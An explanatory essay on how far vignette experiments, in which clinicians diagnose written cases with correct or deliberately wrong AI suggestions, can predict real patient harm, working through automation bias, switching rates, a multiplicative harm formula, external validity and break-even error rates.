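# How well do vignette experiments predict clinical harm from diagnostic AI?

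## What do vignette experiments on diagnostic AI measure?

Diagnostic AI is software that suggests a diagnosis to a clinician. It includes programs that read electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity), list possible diseases based on symptoms, or look for disease in X-ray images, as well as large language models such as ChatGPT. All of them are sometimes wrong, and a clinician who trusts a wrong suggestion may abandon a correct diagnosis. Researchers often study this with vignette experiments, in which clinicians diagnose written or recorded cases instead of patients in their care.

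Clinicians in these experiments tend to do worse when they see a wrong suggestion from the AI. It is much less clear how many patients would be injured if the same clinicians used the same software at work. Any answer has to start from what the experimenters record, which is less than a reader would expect from headlines about "AI misleading doctors".

### How an experiment runs

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) wrote vignettes from the records of 45 patients treated at a large academic hospital for acute respiratory failure, a severe shortness of breath. Three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term disease of the airways). A patient may have any combination of the three, or none. Several physicians had reviewed each chart retrospectively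 and decided which causes were present, and the researchers treated their verdict as the correct answer. Each vignette included the patient's history, medications, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray.

In an online survey, 259 clinicians from nine US states worked through nine cases each. The survey took about 20 minutes and paid a $50 gift card. The researchers asked the clinicians to treat every case as a real encounter and did not tell them the study's full purpose. The first three cases came without AI. The other six came with a model's scores from 0 to 100 for the three diseases, but for about half the participants the researchers hid every wrong score and a few right ones. Clinicians then entered a probability for each disease and decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics (drugs that drain excess fluid) for heart failure and steroids for COPD. A choice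 counted as correct if it fitted the chart reviewers' diagnosis. For diseases the model scored wrongly, clinicians without AI chose the right treatment 62% of the time, compared with 50% for clinicians who had seen the wrong score.

Other teams vary every part of this design. The case may be fictitious, a microscope image, or a spoken conversation with a simulated patient. Some researchers score a single diagnosis as right or wrong, and others award points for reasoning. Jabbour and colleagues used wrong suggestions that their model had really made, and picked cases to include them. In many other experiments, the researchers write the wrong suggestions themselves or build a model to make them. A wrong suggestion that experimenters place in a study on purpose is called a seeded error.

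The usual explanation for the fall in accuracy is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without giving due weight to evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it similarly and traces the idea to settings such as aviation. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into omission errors, in which the user misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, in which the user adopts something false that the system put forward. Experiments with seeded suggestions mostly detect commission errors. The bias may have little to do with machines. Sánchez's review of the field, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), describes an experiment that attributed the same incorrect advice either to an AI system or to a human expert. Physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

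### Observing a switch and inferring one

Automation bias is a state of mind that researchers can't observe directly, but they can observe when a clinician who has the right diagnosis sees a wrong suggestion and switches to a wrong answer. The switching rate is the share of cases in which this happens, among those where the clinician was initially right and the suggestion was wrong. To measure it, researchers must record the clinician's diagnosis of each case both before and after the advice.

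Some experimenters collect both. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate shown. They report that wrong advice overturned correct first assessments at a rate of about 7%, and cite earlier work in other specialties that found rates of 6% to 11%.

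Percentages like these are hard to interpret without their denominators. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, professors of otology and hospital residents made 1,300 readings of ear images, before and after AI support. With it, they corrected 384 of their own errors but changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46, the AI had agreed with the clinician's correct diagnosis, so wrong advice cannot explain the change. The AI was wrong in the other 13, which are 1% of all readings but between 28% and 41% of the readings in which the clinician was right and the AI wrong. The published counts give only a range for the second figure because some clinicians switched to a third diagnosis that was neither their own nor the AI's. The first figure is low because the AI was seldom wrong when the clinician was right.

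Even researchers who record participants' answers both before and after AI feedback sometimes report only the net change in accuracy. In a radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback (9.6 points among students). The 4.8-point fall could mean that about five in every hundred answers switched from right to wrong, or that about twelve did and seven switched from wrong to right.

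Where the answer is a number, a first estimate also lets researchers measure partial movement. The standard index is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A pathologist who first puts the tumour cells at 40%, sees an AI figure of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5, on a scale from zero (no effect) to one (full adoption). Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's figure counted for nearly as much in the final answer as the expert's own first estimate. That much influence matters when the advice is bad, but few of the resulting changes would count as a switch from right to wrong.

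Many experimenters don't ask clinicians for a diagnosis before showing them the software's advice. They compare the accuracy of clinicians who saw wrong advice with that of clinicians who saw good advice or none, and treat the difference as the effect of the wrong advice. When a clinician gives the same wrong answer as the software, the experimenters can't tell whether the clinician switched to it or would have made that mistake anyway.

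Physicians often make the same error as an AI without seeing its suggestion, so matching errors alone don't show deference. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family physicians hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, using deliberately hard cases. An AI assistant, made by a company to which the paper has ties, listened to every consultation, but the physicians saw its suggestions in only 140 of them, chosen at random. When its leading suggestion was wrong and visible, the physician's first-listed diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the leading suggestion was wrong but hidden, the physician's first-listed diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 (40%). The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval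 from −2.7 to +36.8, so the result is consistent with the visible suggestions having no effect on this kind of error.

Before-and-after designs can also mislead, because some experts would change a right answer to a wrong one after a two-week gap even without advice. Committing to a diagnosis first may make clinicians more likely to defend it, or more alert to disagreement, than if they saw the software's opinion with the rest of the chart. Only before-and-after designs show whether individual clinicians switched answers, but a well-run comparison of randomly assigned groups gives the average effect of the advice on final answers. That average is useful for forecasting harm because a wrong final diagnosis is as bad for the patient whether or not the doctor first had the right one.

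### A deliberately biased model, 2022–23

In December 2023, *JAMA* published an experiment by Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and colleagues, the predecessor of the respiratory-failure study above. It tested whether clinicians would notice that a model was basing its ratings of chest X-rays on something irrelevant if they could see what the model was using. The experiment is now dated, both because of the kind of model it used and because data collection ended in January 2023, before language models had much of a place in clinical work.

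The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states. The Hospitalist, a trade publication, reports that each saw nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure and assessed each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and COPD. Two vignettes came without AI predictions and served as the baseline, three came with predictions from a standard model, three with predictions from a biased model, and one with the advice of a hypothetical colleague. The registration record, the University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three versions of the biased model. One always rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over. Another did the same for heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and the third did so for COPD whenever the researchers had applied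 a certain filter to the X-ray. Each participant saw only one version, and its predictions for the other two diseases were standard.

A random half of the clinicians, 226 of them, also saw an explanation in the form of a heatmap over the X-ray, marking the regions behind the prediction. When the model was biased, the heatmap revealed the bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, it highlighted features such as low bone density in patients over 80, which is a sign of age and is irrelevant to diagnosing a lung infection.

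| What the clinicians saw | Change from the 73% baseline, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about two of the eleven lost points. Jabbour had expected participants to see that the model was relying on the wrong part of the image and to discount its output, and told The Hospitalist that the result was a surprise. In one case, the heatmap highlighted the collarbones and vertebrae of a patient who did not have pneumonia, and some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

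Two features of the design limit what the eleven points can mean. First, the baseline came from different vignettes, so the researchers never had a clinician's unaided diagnosis of a case for which the biased model then gave a prediction. The figure is therefore a fall in average accuracy, not the share of diagnoses that clinicians changed after seeing the prediction. Second, the model was biased only towards calling disease present, so the loss was in specificity, the ability to rule out disease in people who do not have it, and the experiment provides little evidence about missed disease. The later study covers both kinds of error because its model's natural mistakes went both ways. When clinicians saw those mistakes, unneeded treatments rose from 40% to 55% of decisions where no treatment was called for, and missed treatments rose from 31% to 41% of decisions where one was. Accuracy fell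 by 12 points in that study, with new participants and unplanned errors, which is a good reason to believe that the first result was not due only to the particular biases it tested.

### Planted errors and AI-trained physicians, 2025

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a study led from Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan and later published in *NEJM AI*, was a harder test of the same concern. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to question them and how to check their output. Between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to work through six vignettes, with access to the usual reference sources and to recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a model since superseded. Consulting the recommendations was optional,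 and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Half of the 44 physicians, chosen at random, received the model's original recommendations. The other 22 received a version with errors planted in three of the six cases. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant ones that a trained doctor should be able to spot.

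The scoring plan in Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025) gave physicians one point for each plausible diagnosis among three, up to two points each for findings in favour and findings against, up to two for the leading diagnosis, and up to two for each sensible next step. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group had written them. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the leading diagnosis alone, the averages were 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

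This trial is strong evidence that wrong advice leads to worse answers even among doctors who have learned to distrust it and are free to ignore it. But every participant had the training, so, as Sánchez points out, the trial cannot show whether training helps. There was also no group without AI, so the gap between the two groups combines the damage from misleading recommendations with the loss of helpful ones. A physician who got no benefit from the three flawed recommendations, without being misled by them, would also have widened the gap. The registration uses the difference in scores as the measure of automation bias and mentions no diagnosis before advice, so here too it is an inference that physicians switched their diagnoses.

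### What the experiments do well

The first strength of both experiments is random assignment. In ordinary practice, doctors who rely on software may be busier, less experienced or faced with harder patients than doctors who do not, and any of these could explain a difference in their errors. Randomly assigning which doctors see the wrong suggestion evens out such differences on average, so a 14-point gap with a confidence interval far from zero is hard to attribute to anything but the advice.

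The experimenters also know the right answer, because experts have already agreed on the diagnosis for each vignette. On a ward, the true diagnosis may emerge only weeks later, at autopsy, or never, and nobody rechecks most of the diagnoses that seemed to work out. Dozens of clinicians can also diagnose the same vignette patient, which never happens in a clinic. Scoring can be very consistent too. In the study by Cusacovich and colleagues, three judges scored the physicians' diagnoses with a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement.

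Planting a false diagnosis in the record of a real patient who is struggling to breathe, to see whether the doctor notices, would be unethical because it would endanger the patient for the sake of research. Jabbour and colleagues add that testing such tools in live care carries some danger even without planted errors, and they present vignette studies as a first step for finding hazards before patients are exposed to them. Vignettes may be the only way to get a controlled measurement for rare and serious software errors.

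### From the form to the patient

External validity is the degree to which a study's result holds for other people, cases, tools, outcomes and settings. Internal validity concerns only whether the measurement was sound under the study's own conditions. For example, a car maker's fuel figure may be accurate for the test track, but a driver with a loaded car in winter traffic will get a different number. A car that does badly on the track will still probably do badly on the road. Sánchez makes this distinction about an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with simulated AI advice. The comparison within each reader was rigorous, but the advice was wrong far more often than that of real systems, and no patient's care depended on the reading, so the size of the effect could not carry over to routine screening.

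The finding that wrong AI advice lowers clinicians' scores looks fairly secure, since it appeared among both American hospital staff using an X-ray model and Pakistani physicians using a language model. The size of the drop is less likely to hold in other settings, because it depends on who takes part, how hard the cases are and how plausible the errors look. Even within the follow-up by Jabbour and colleagues, which tested a single tool, wrong predictions lowered the scores of nurse practitioners and physician assistants by 18 points and those of physicians by 10.

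Vignette experiments also measure a different outcome from clinical harm. They record wrong answers on a survey form, while clinical harm is injury to a patient that results from care or the lack of it: death, disability, a longer or more painful illness, or the ill effects of unnecessary treatment. For example, a clinician might follow the biased model and tick "pneumonia" for an 85-year-old woman who has heart failure but no pneumonia. The試験 form would record one error, but the same mistake in a hospital could have different results. She might receive antibiotics for two days until a colleague stops them, and suffer no harm. She might have a severe reaction to the drug. If the false diagnosis leads the clinician to miss her heart failure, she might go without the diuretic she needs. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that undertreatment may do more damage than overtreatment in respiratory failure,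 but scoring by percentage correct counts both as equal errors.

Cusacovich and colleagues calculate that for about every eight consultations in which the assistant was used, one additional consultation had a correct diagnosis on the physician's list. They modelled this figure on the "number needed to treat" of drug trials, but warn against reading it as a benefit to patients because they did not measure patients' health.

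Figures for diagnostic error in general, with or without software, give a rough sense of how often errors cause injury. Sánchez cites an estimate that diagnostic errors affect about 12 million American adults a year in outpatient care alone. Sánchez also cites an estimate that diagnostic errors in any setting kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people in the United States each year. The estimates come from different teams using different methods, and the second excludes harm from which patients recover. If both are roughly right, at most about one in fifteen diagnostic errors causes death or permanent disability.

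## What lies between a wrong suggestion and a harmed patient?

A wrong suggestion injures a patient only if several other things go wrong too. The clinician has to give up a diagnosis that was right, everyone else has to miss the mistake until it is too late, and the mistake has to be one that does damage. Multiplying the chances of these steps gives the number of injuries to expect:

expected harms = N × e × c × s × u × h

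N is the number of consultations in which a clinician sees a suggestion. The other terms are probabilities, and each covers only the cases that have passed through the steps before it. For example, c is the clinician's unaided accuracy in the cases that the software gets wrong, not their general accuracy.

| Term | Meaning | What a vignette experiment provides |
|---|---|---|
| e | Chance that the suggestion is wrong | Nothing about practice: the designers fix it when they choose cases and errors |
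| c | Chance that the clinician would have been right unaided | An estimate, if clinicians also diagnose the cases without advice |
| s | Switching rate | An estimate, if researchers record a diagnosis before and after the advice |
| u | Chance that nobody catches the error in time | Nothing |
| h | Chance that an uncaught error injures the patient | Nothing |

Experimenters who record no first diagnosis can sometimes still estimate a lower bound on s. In the second respiratory-failure study by Jabbour and colleagues, wrong scores lowered correct treatment choices from 62% to 50%. If the two sets of decisions were otherwise comparable, the wrong scores changed at least 12 of every 62 correct choices, or 19%, to incorrect ones. The true share is higher if some clinicians who would have chosen badly chose well after seeing the wrong score.

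Switches can be very rare even when the switching rate is high. In the study of ear images, s was at least 28%, but e × c × s was only 1%.

A vignette ends when the participant submits an answer, so it provides no information about u and h. On a ward, the doctor may reconsider the diagnosis because a laboratory result doesn't fit it, a radiologist reads the same X-ray differently, or the patient fails to improve. Some patients get better even when the recorded diagnosis is wrong.

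The formula counts only one kind of harm. It leaves out wrong suggestions that reinforce a mistake the clinician was already making, and it doesn't subtract the injuries that correct suggestions prevent. It therefore can't determine whether a hospital should use the software.

### An invented example

Suppose clinicians see suggestions in 1,000 consultations, with e = 8%, c = 60%, s = 20%, u = 50% and h = 10%. These numbers are made up to show the arithmetic.

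The software is wrong in 80 of 1,000 consultations. In 48 of those, the clinician would have been right without it, and in one in five of the 48, or 9.6, the clinician switches to a wrong diagnosis. Colleagues, tests or the patient's progress expose half of these mistakes in time, which leaves 4.8. One in ten of those causes an injury, so the expected number of injuries is about 0.5, or one in roughly 2,000 consultations.

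Suppose a researcher recruits the same clinicians for an experiment in which half of the suggestions are wrong. Over 1,000 cases, there are 500 wrong suggestions, 300 of them in cases the clinician would have got right. The clinicians make 60 wrong switches instead of 9.6. They are exactly as easy to mislead as before, and the count is more than six times higher only because the researcher chose a different e.

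The terms that a vignette experiment doesn't measure can matter even more. If u might be anything from 20% to 80% and h anything from 2% to 20%, the 9.6 switches lead to between 0.04 and 1.5 injuries, a fortyfold range. Recruiting more participants would narrow the estimate of s but not that range. The national estimates of diagnostic error in the previous section give a rough upper limit of about one death or permanent disability for every fifteen errors. But those estimates cover diagnostic errors from all causes, and colleagues may catch errors that begin with software more or less often than others.

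### Where multiplying averages fails

The product is exact when each term is measured only on the cases that remain after the previous step. But a forecaster is more likely to have an error rate from the software's maker, an accuracy figure from one study and a switching rate from another. Multiplying these averages gives the wrong answer when the terms rise and fall together.

AI errors and clinician errors may cluster on the same hard cases. To see what difference this makes, split the invented 1,000 consultations into 500 easy ones, in which unaided clinicians are right 90% of the time, and 500 hard ones, in which they are right 30% of the time. Their average is still 60%. The software's average error rate is 8% in every row of this table, and only the location of its errors changes:

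| AI error rate in easy and hard cases | Easy cases with AI wrong, clinician right | Hard cases with AI wrong, clinician right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% and 8% | 36 | 12 | 48 |
| 2% and 14% | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| 14% and 2% | 63 | 3 | 66 |

At a switching rate of 20%, these totals produce 9.6, 6 and 13.2 wrong switches. Software that makes mistakes on the same cases as doctors causes fewer wrong switches than software that makes different mistakes, because doctors have fewer correct diagnoses to abandon. A model that diagnoses pneumonia in everyone over 80, like one that Jabbour and colleagues built, would be wrong about many patients whom a doctor would find easy to diagnose.

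In simulated consultations by Cusacovich and colleagues, physicians who could not see the assistant's wrong suggestion still made the same mistake in 19 of 47 cases, which is some evidence of overlap. In that set, c was therefore at most 60%, and lower if any of the other 28 physicians made a different mistake. The researchers deliberately chose hard cases, though, so the overlap could be smaller in an ordinary clinic.

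Overlap doesn't necessarily reduce harm, because clinicians who are unsure may also defer more. If the hypothetical clinicians switch in 10% of easy cases and 40% of hard ones, software that errs mainly on hard cases causes 9.3 wrong switches, almost the same number as simple multiplication gave. The two mistakes in that calculation cancel out here, but only figures for each kind of case could show that they would.

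The danger of an error may also be correlated with the chance that colleagues catch it. Suppose that of 100 wrong switches, 80 are minor, with a 2% chance of injury if uncaught, and 20 are dangerous, with a 42% chance. The average h is 10%. If colleagues miss 60% of the minor errors but only 10% of the dangerous ones, because a diagnosis that could kill gets a second opinion, the average u is 50%. Multiplying the averages predicts five injuries, but the correct expected total is 1.8. Other diseases are dangerous because they leave no time for checking, as when a doctor mistakes a heart attack for indigestion and sends the patient home. If colleagues miss 90% of the dangerous errors and 40% of the minor ones, the averages are unchanged but the expected total is 8.2.

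Finally, how a suggestion misleads a clinician may affect the chance of catching the mistake. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, separate two biases that can lead to the same wrong diagnosis. In anchoring, a clinician gives too much weight to an early piece of information. In confirmation bias, the clinician adopts a hypothesis and then looks for evidence in its favour, for instance by ordering tests that could support it and neglecting tests that could rule it out. Confirmation bias therefore raises u, because the clinician collects less of the evidence that might have exposed the error. A vignette that supplies all the test results at the start gives clinicians little opportunity to search selectively.

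### People, treatments, outcomes and settings

Even if an experiment measures s perfectly, s may differ outside that experiment. In their widely used textbook *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) ask whether a causal relationship holds across variations in persons, treatments, outcomes and settings. Their scheme builds on the work of the psychologist Lee Cronbach. Each of the four kinds of variation affects different terms of the harm chain.

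Differences between clinicians affect c and s. If wrong predictions lower diagnostic accuracy by 10 points among physicians and 18 among other clinicians, as in the second study by Jabbour and colleagues, accuracy would fall by 10.8 points in a hospital where physicians make 90% of the diagnoses and by 14 points in one where they make half. This reweighting is valid only if the physicians who answered the survey respond to advice much as other physicians do, and volunteers may not. Shadish and colleagues describe a job-training experiment in which only 5% of the people invited volunteered, and those who did well were unusually adventurous.

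In these experiments the "treatment" is the suggestion, including how plausible its errors are and how long the clinician has used the software. Duration has mattered in other fields. One American trial guaranteed poor families an income for three years. A later trial guaranteed some families an income for twenty years, because its designers suspected that people would behave differently if the money looked permanent. Similarly, a clinician who uses a program only during a 20-minute online survey may treat it differently from one who has used it every day for a year.

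The program may also have changed by the time anyone reads the results. The model in the Lahore trial already has successors, which make different mistakes. Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, calls this a problem of "temporal validity", meaning that a finding loses its value as the thing under study changes. Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021) also add time, along with mechanisms, to the usual four headings for external validity.

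Settings matter mostly because they change u. A hospital that buys diagnostic software might keep the second reading that used to catch errors or drop it to save money, and the same switch would have different consequences in each case. The setting can also change s. Martínez and Martínez point out that fatigue, interruptions and having other patients to see could make bias worse in practice than in a quiet survey, while examining the patient and talking to colleagues could counter it.

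A difference in outcomes is harder to correct than the other differences. A cancer drug can look good or bad depending on whether researchers measure quality of life, survival without spread of the tumour, or survival, and Shadish and colleagues observe that lay people mean only the last when they speak of a cure. Recruiting more typical clinicians, or weighting their answers to match a hospital's staff, will improve the estimate of s. But no weighting can estimate injuries from answers on a form, because the form contains no information about u or h.

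The textbook also warns that a cause may produce the same result through different mechanisms in different settings. A new insurance scheme might cut costs in charitable hospitals by removing middle managers and in commercial ones by reducing services to patients. Similarly, diagnostic software in a vignette works by changing a clinician's mind about a fixed set of facts, but on a ward it may work largely by determining which facts the clinician looks for.

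Shadish and colleagues defend extrapolating beyond the conditions studied, which some scientists would oppose, because neither science nor government could function without it. They find it reasonable because usually only some features change, as when an anti-smoking programme moves from private firms to public offices. They can't think of a plausible case in which every feature would differ. The step from vignettes to injuries comes close to such a case, because the tool, the outcome and the setting may all change at once, though the participants are at least real clinicians.

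### Direction and size

The direction of an effect in a new setting is much easier to predict than its size. Shadish and colleagues usually consider it enough to predict the direction. In the collections of studies they had examined, the sign of an effect often stayed the same while its size varied a great deal, and a policymaker who must apply one rule to a whole country mainly fears that it will help in some places and hurt in others. But they make an exception for outcomes such as death, where small differences in size can matter greatly. Injury from misdiagnosis is also such an outcome, because a hospital would respond very differently to one injury in 2,000 consultations than to one in 200,000, even though the effect has the same sign.

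Economists have had a similar argument about laboratory games. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, hold that most such studies promise only a direction, and they note that even Levitt and List, the best-known critics of laboratory work, accept that the direction will probably carry over. To show what each claim requires, they borrow a model from Falk and Heckman in which an outcome Y depends on all of its causes:

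Y = f(X₁, X₂, X₃, …)

An experimenter changes one cause, X₁, and holds the others constant. For the size of its effect on the outcome Y to carry over outside the experiment, the effect must not depend on the levels of the other causes, and Y must change in proportion to X₁. For the direction alone to carry over, Y needs only to move the same way whenever X₁ rises, whatever the levels of the other causes.

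The harm chain passes the test for direction but not for size. Its terms multiply, so the effect of each depends on all the others. In the invented example, raising s by ten percentage points adds 0.24 injuries per 1,000 consultations when e is 8% and 1.5 when e is 50%. Raising s can't reduce injuries, because none of the terms is negative. So if wrong suggestions lead clinicians away from right answers in a survey, it is reasonable to expect some effect in the same direction at work, but not one of 14 points.

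Vignette experiments are a less reliable guide to whether the software helps or harms overall, because that depends on how many diagnoses it corrects as well as how many it spoils. Suppose that the invented clinicians also accept a right suggestion in 20% of the cases they would otherwise have got wrong, and that they are right unaided in 60% of cases, whether or not the software is right. If e is 8%, as in the clinic, the software corrects about 74 diagnoses per 1,000 cases and spoils 9.6. If e is 50%, as in the experiment, it corrects 40 and spoils 60. The software would therefore improve diagnosis overall in the clinic but worsen it in the experiment, even with the same clinicians and equally persuasive suggestions.

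*Research in the Psychological Laboratory* compared effect sizes from laboratory and field studies of subjects such as aggression, leadership and memory, and found considerable agreement. Agreement has been strongest for research on behaviour at work, while effects from social psychology have most often changed sign between the laboratory and the field. These results are not specific to doctors using software, so they justify only a presumption that an effect found in a vignette experiment will have the same direction in the clinic.

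### What can happen and how often it does

Clinicians switch to wrong diagnoses in vignette experiments, and people sometimes conclude from this that diagnostic AI harms patients. That conclusion depends on several unstated premises, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The opening claim, that clinicians switch in vignettes, is sound, since Rosbach and colleagues, among others, observed switches directly.

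The argument also requires clinicians to sometimes switch to a wrong suggestion at work, though not necessarily as often as in vignette experiments. This would be false only if working with real patients made clinicians immune to bad advice, not just more vigilant.

Harm also requires software in actual use to be wrong in cases that clinicians would get right. Planted errors can't show that this happens, because researchers put them there. The natural errors in the ear study and the later respiratory-failure study are better evidence, although both teams chose which images or patients to include.

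Vignettes don't support the two remaining premises, that some of the mistakes go uncaught and that some of those injure people. The evidence for both comes from the record of diagnostic error in general, which includes many mistakes that nobody caught in time. There is no obvious reason why mistakes that began with a computer would always be caught in time.

Together, the premises make it very likely that wrong suggestions injure some patients, because N is so large. In 100 million consultations, the invented values give 48,000 injuries, and the lowest values of u and h considered above still give nearly 4,000. But the premises don't support any particular number of injuries, or the claim that patients are worse off on balance.

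Vignette experiments can be useful even if they are unrealistic. The psychologist Douglas Mook argued in 1983 that many experimenters want to find out whether something can happen at all, rather than forecast everyday behaviour, so an artificial finding may be of interest even if the thing rarely happens. Shadish and colleagues make the same point with the example of physicists who create new elements in accelerators without expecting to introduce them into the world. On this view, an experiment can show that seeing wrong advice causes clinicians to give wrong answers, without estimating how often this happens in hospitals.

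Psychologists at the University of Wisconsin–Madison accept Mook's point but think their field has relied on it too much. Their paper, *On effects that do occur versus effects that can be made to occur* (2023), describes how experimenters choose materials and tasks that make an effect as visible as possible, then seldom check how often such conditions arise. In one study it discusses, people judged invented food additives to be more harmful when the names were hard to pronounce. Later researchers found the same effect with the original ten names, but it disappeared when they used 50 new names generated by a standard procedure.

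Researchers who write wrong suggestions by hand will naturally write persuasive ones, so planted diagnostic errors may also mislead clinicians more than real ones do. But accuracy still fell when Jabbour and colleagues used a model's natural mistakes, which supports the vignette experiments on this point. Their result doesn't show how often a clinician would meet such mistakes.

The Wisconsin paper also compares psychology with drug development, in which researchers screen thousands of molecules that do something in a test tube and discard more than 99% of them after trials in more complex conditions. The comparison fits cures better than hazards. A company needs to know that a drug works in patients before selling it, but a hospital can sensibly guard against a possible danger if the precaution takes little effort. Vignette results are enough reason to ask clinicians to note their own diagnosis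 before they open the software's, but not to withdraw a program that may be correcting more diagnoses than it spoils, because that decision depends on how often it does each.

Mook's defence also limits what researchers who use it can claim. If they say that their cases only had to show what is possible, they can't also offer the percentage of clinicians misled as a forecast for a hospital. They also have to use "mechanism" in its modest sense. Martínez and Martínez accept that a diagnosis suggested by the patient swayed physicians in one experiment, but argue that the design can't show whether anchoring or confirmation bias produced the effect, because nobody recorded what the physicians suspected beforehand. They propose asking some participants for a diagnosis before the suggestion and others only after it, and tracking which tests each participant requests. The test requests would also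 give a first indication of whether a misled clinician is likely to discover the mistake.

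## How much does the rate of planted errors distort the result?

If a program is wrong in one case out of fifty, a clinician who works through ten vignettes will most likely see no wrong suggestions. Researchers studying wrong suggestions therefore have to add more of them. The Lahore team planted errors in three of six vignettes. Dratsch and colleagues gave wrong suggestions for 12 of 40 mammograms, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. In Milan, Filippo Pesapane and colleagues altered 30% of an AI's ratings of 200 mammograms. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, they acknowledge that this is far above the error rate of a system in clinical use.

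A high rate of planted errors lowers the average result even when clinicians are no easier to mislead than they are at work, as in the previous section's invented example. Anyone who knows the AI's true error rate can correct for this with simple arithmetic. But a high error rate may also change how clinicians treat the AI's suggestions, which is much harder to correct for.

### The break-even error rate

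Suppose that right suggestions raise clinicians' accuracy by B percentage points in the cases where they appear, and that wrong suggestions lower it by H points in the cases where they appear. In the harm chain, H is roughly c × s, the chance that a clinician starts out right and then switches. If the suggestion is wrong in a share e of all cases, then

net effect = (1 − e) × B − e × H

Benefit and damage cancel when (1 − e) × B equals e × H, which gives

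break-even error rate = B ÷ (B + H)

Suppose a correct suggestion improves clinicians' performance by B = 10 points and a wrong one worsens it by H = 20. If half of the suggestions are wrong, the software adds 5 points and takes away 10, so clinicians do 5 points worse with it. If one suggestion in ten is wrong, it adds 9 points and takes away 2, so they do 7 points better. The break-even error rate is 33%, and an experimenter can make this software look harmful or helpful just by choosing a rate above or below that.

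Researchers who study automation outside medicine often use a fixed threshold instead. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites Wickens and Dixon's threshold of about 70–75% reliability, below which people may do worse with an automated aid than without it. By the formula, a threshold of 70% is right only if a wrong suggestion lowers accuracy 2.3 times as much as a right one raises it. There is no reason to expect that ratio for every program and group of clinicians.

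### A trial in which half the lists were wrong

*Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021) describes a small trial at Dokkyo Medical University in Japan. Twenty-two physicians, from interns to senior staff, diagnosed 16 written cases. A program had compiled each case from information that a real patient entered before seeing a doctor. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, also saw the program's list of ten possible diagnoses. Everyone had two minutes per case to write down up to three diagnoses, and an answer counted as correct if any of them was right. The researchers chose the cases so that the list contained the true diagnosis in exactly eight of the 16.

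Physicians with the list were right in 57.4% of cases and physicians without it in 56.3%. The difference of 1.1 points (95% confidence interval −9.8 to 12.1) suggests that the list hardly mattered, but the two halves of the case set give a different picture:

| Cases | Correct with the list | Correct without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| List contained the true diagnosis | 74 of 88 (84%) | 65 of 88 (74%) | +10 points |
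| List lacked the true diagnosis | 27 of 88 (31%) | 34 of 88 (39%) | −8 points |

(The paper gives 64 in place of 65 at one point, but its totals add up only with 65.)

So B is about 10 and H about 8, and the break-even rate is 10 ÷ (10 + 8), or 56%. The researchers set e at 50%, close enough to break-even that benefit and damage nearly cancelled. With the same B and H, a list that was wrong in 10% of cases would have raised accuracy by about 8 points.

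These figures illustrate the formula but are of little other use. If every answer were independent, B could range from −2 to +22 points and H from −6 to +22, so either could be zero. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because each group had only 11 physicians and everyone diagnosed the same 16 cases. The physicians also had only the history and vital signs, with no examination or test results.

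The table also shows the overlap between human and machine errors described in the previous section. Physicians without the list were right on 39% of the cases that the program got wrong, compared with 74% of the cases it got right, so there were fewer right answers that a wrong list could change. If a better program makes errors only on the very hardest cases, H will be smaller for that reason alone.

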